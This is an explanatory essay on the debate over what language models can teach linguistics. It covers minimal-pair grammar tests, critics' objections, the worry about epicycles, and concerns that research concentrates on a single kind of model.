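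Sentence probabilities can be a misleading test of a language model's grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give the example of GPT-2, which assigns the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Tests such as BLiMP largely avoid this problem by pairing nearly identical sentences, a method that linguists and psychologists developed to study people. The method is also useful outside language, as in Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's arithmetic test.

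Futrell and Mahowald argue more broadly that linguistics and research on language models need each other. In their view, models are working examples of how a system can learn grammatical structure from text, but they don't replace theories of grammar. Linguistic theory supplies the concepts that researchers look for inside the models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) replies to the commentaries that the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with the article.

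Some critics deny that language models can inform linguistics. Bolhuis and colleagues, as quoted by Futrell and Mahowald, call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and work with strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings can still learn hierarchy, and that researchers using probes and interventions have found such structure inside models. This is a good answer to the claim that models can't represent grammar in principle, but it has less force against the objection about data, since a child hears far less language than a large model is trained on.

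A more difficult objection is that networks may be like the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Ptolemy could reproduce any planet's path by adding enough circles, so his success didn't explain why planets move as they do. If a network can likewise learn any pattern, its command of English reveals little about language. Researchers can test this by training networks on invented languages. If networks learn some rules much more easily than others, they aren't neutral learners, and researchers can compare their learning biases with those of people.

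Resnik, like Nair and Phillips, accepts that models use language impressively but doubts that they explain how people process it. Two systems can produce the same sentences by different methods. This seriously limits what models can teach us about the mind, but it matters less for understanding how the models themselves work.

Murphy and colleagues argue that models don't learn grammar as people do and miss fundamental principles of linguistic structure. One of their prompts defined an invented word and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy's team intended, though Futrell and Mahowald weren't sure of the answer themselves. They also doubt that a question about grammar tests the same ability as ordinary writing. Hu and Frank's comparison of the two kinds of grammar test supports that doubt.

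Researchers who build models may not need a theory of grammar. *Linguistics and Language Models*, by Rogers, Schneider and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 seminar of 40 scholars. Mark Johnson argued there that models' command of language is already good enough for most practical purposes, and that enormous training sets make it unnecessary to build in grammatical structure. He thought linguists could contribute mainly by evaluating models and explaining how they work. Comparing language with other skills requires linguists' help with both. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, could look for grammar circuits only because they had tasks that isolated particular points of grammar. But knowing how grammatical agreement works won't explain how a model adds if separate parts of the network do the adding.

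### When everyone studies the same kind of model

Rogers and Luccioni worry that researchers who believe large language models are robust, general-purpose and constantly acquiring new abilities will have little reason to study anything else, and so will be less likely to develop alternatives or notice gaps in their own knowledge. High training costs make this worse because most universities cannot train comparable models or check the companies' claims. Rogers and Luccioni cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. They recommend protecting a variety of approaches, partly by reviewing papers on unfashionable topics fairly, and advise against using closed models as the standard of comparison.

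Concentrating on one kind of model also has advantages. Hundreds of researchers can reuse the same open models and tests, and when a method works on one model, they can quickly try it on another. Some useful research on these models doesn't require a large budget, as Karvonen's small chess networks show.

Forecasting offers some support for the worry. Researchers had built several forecasting systems around large language models before Tan and colleagues tested much smaller networks and found that they usually performed as well.
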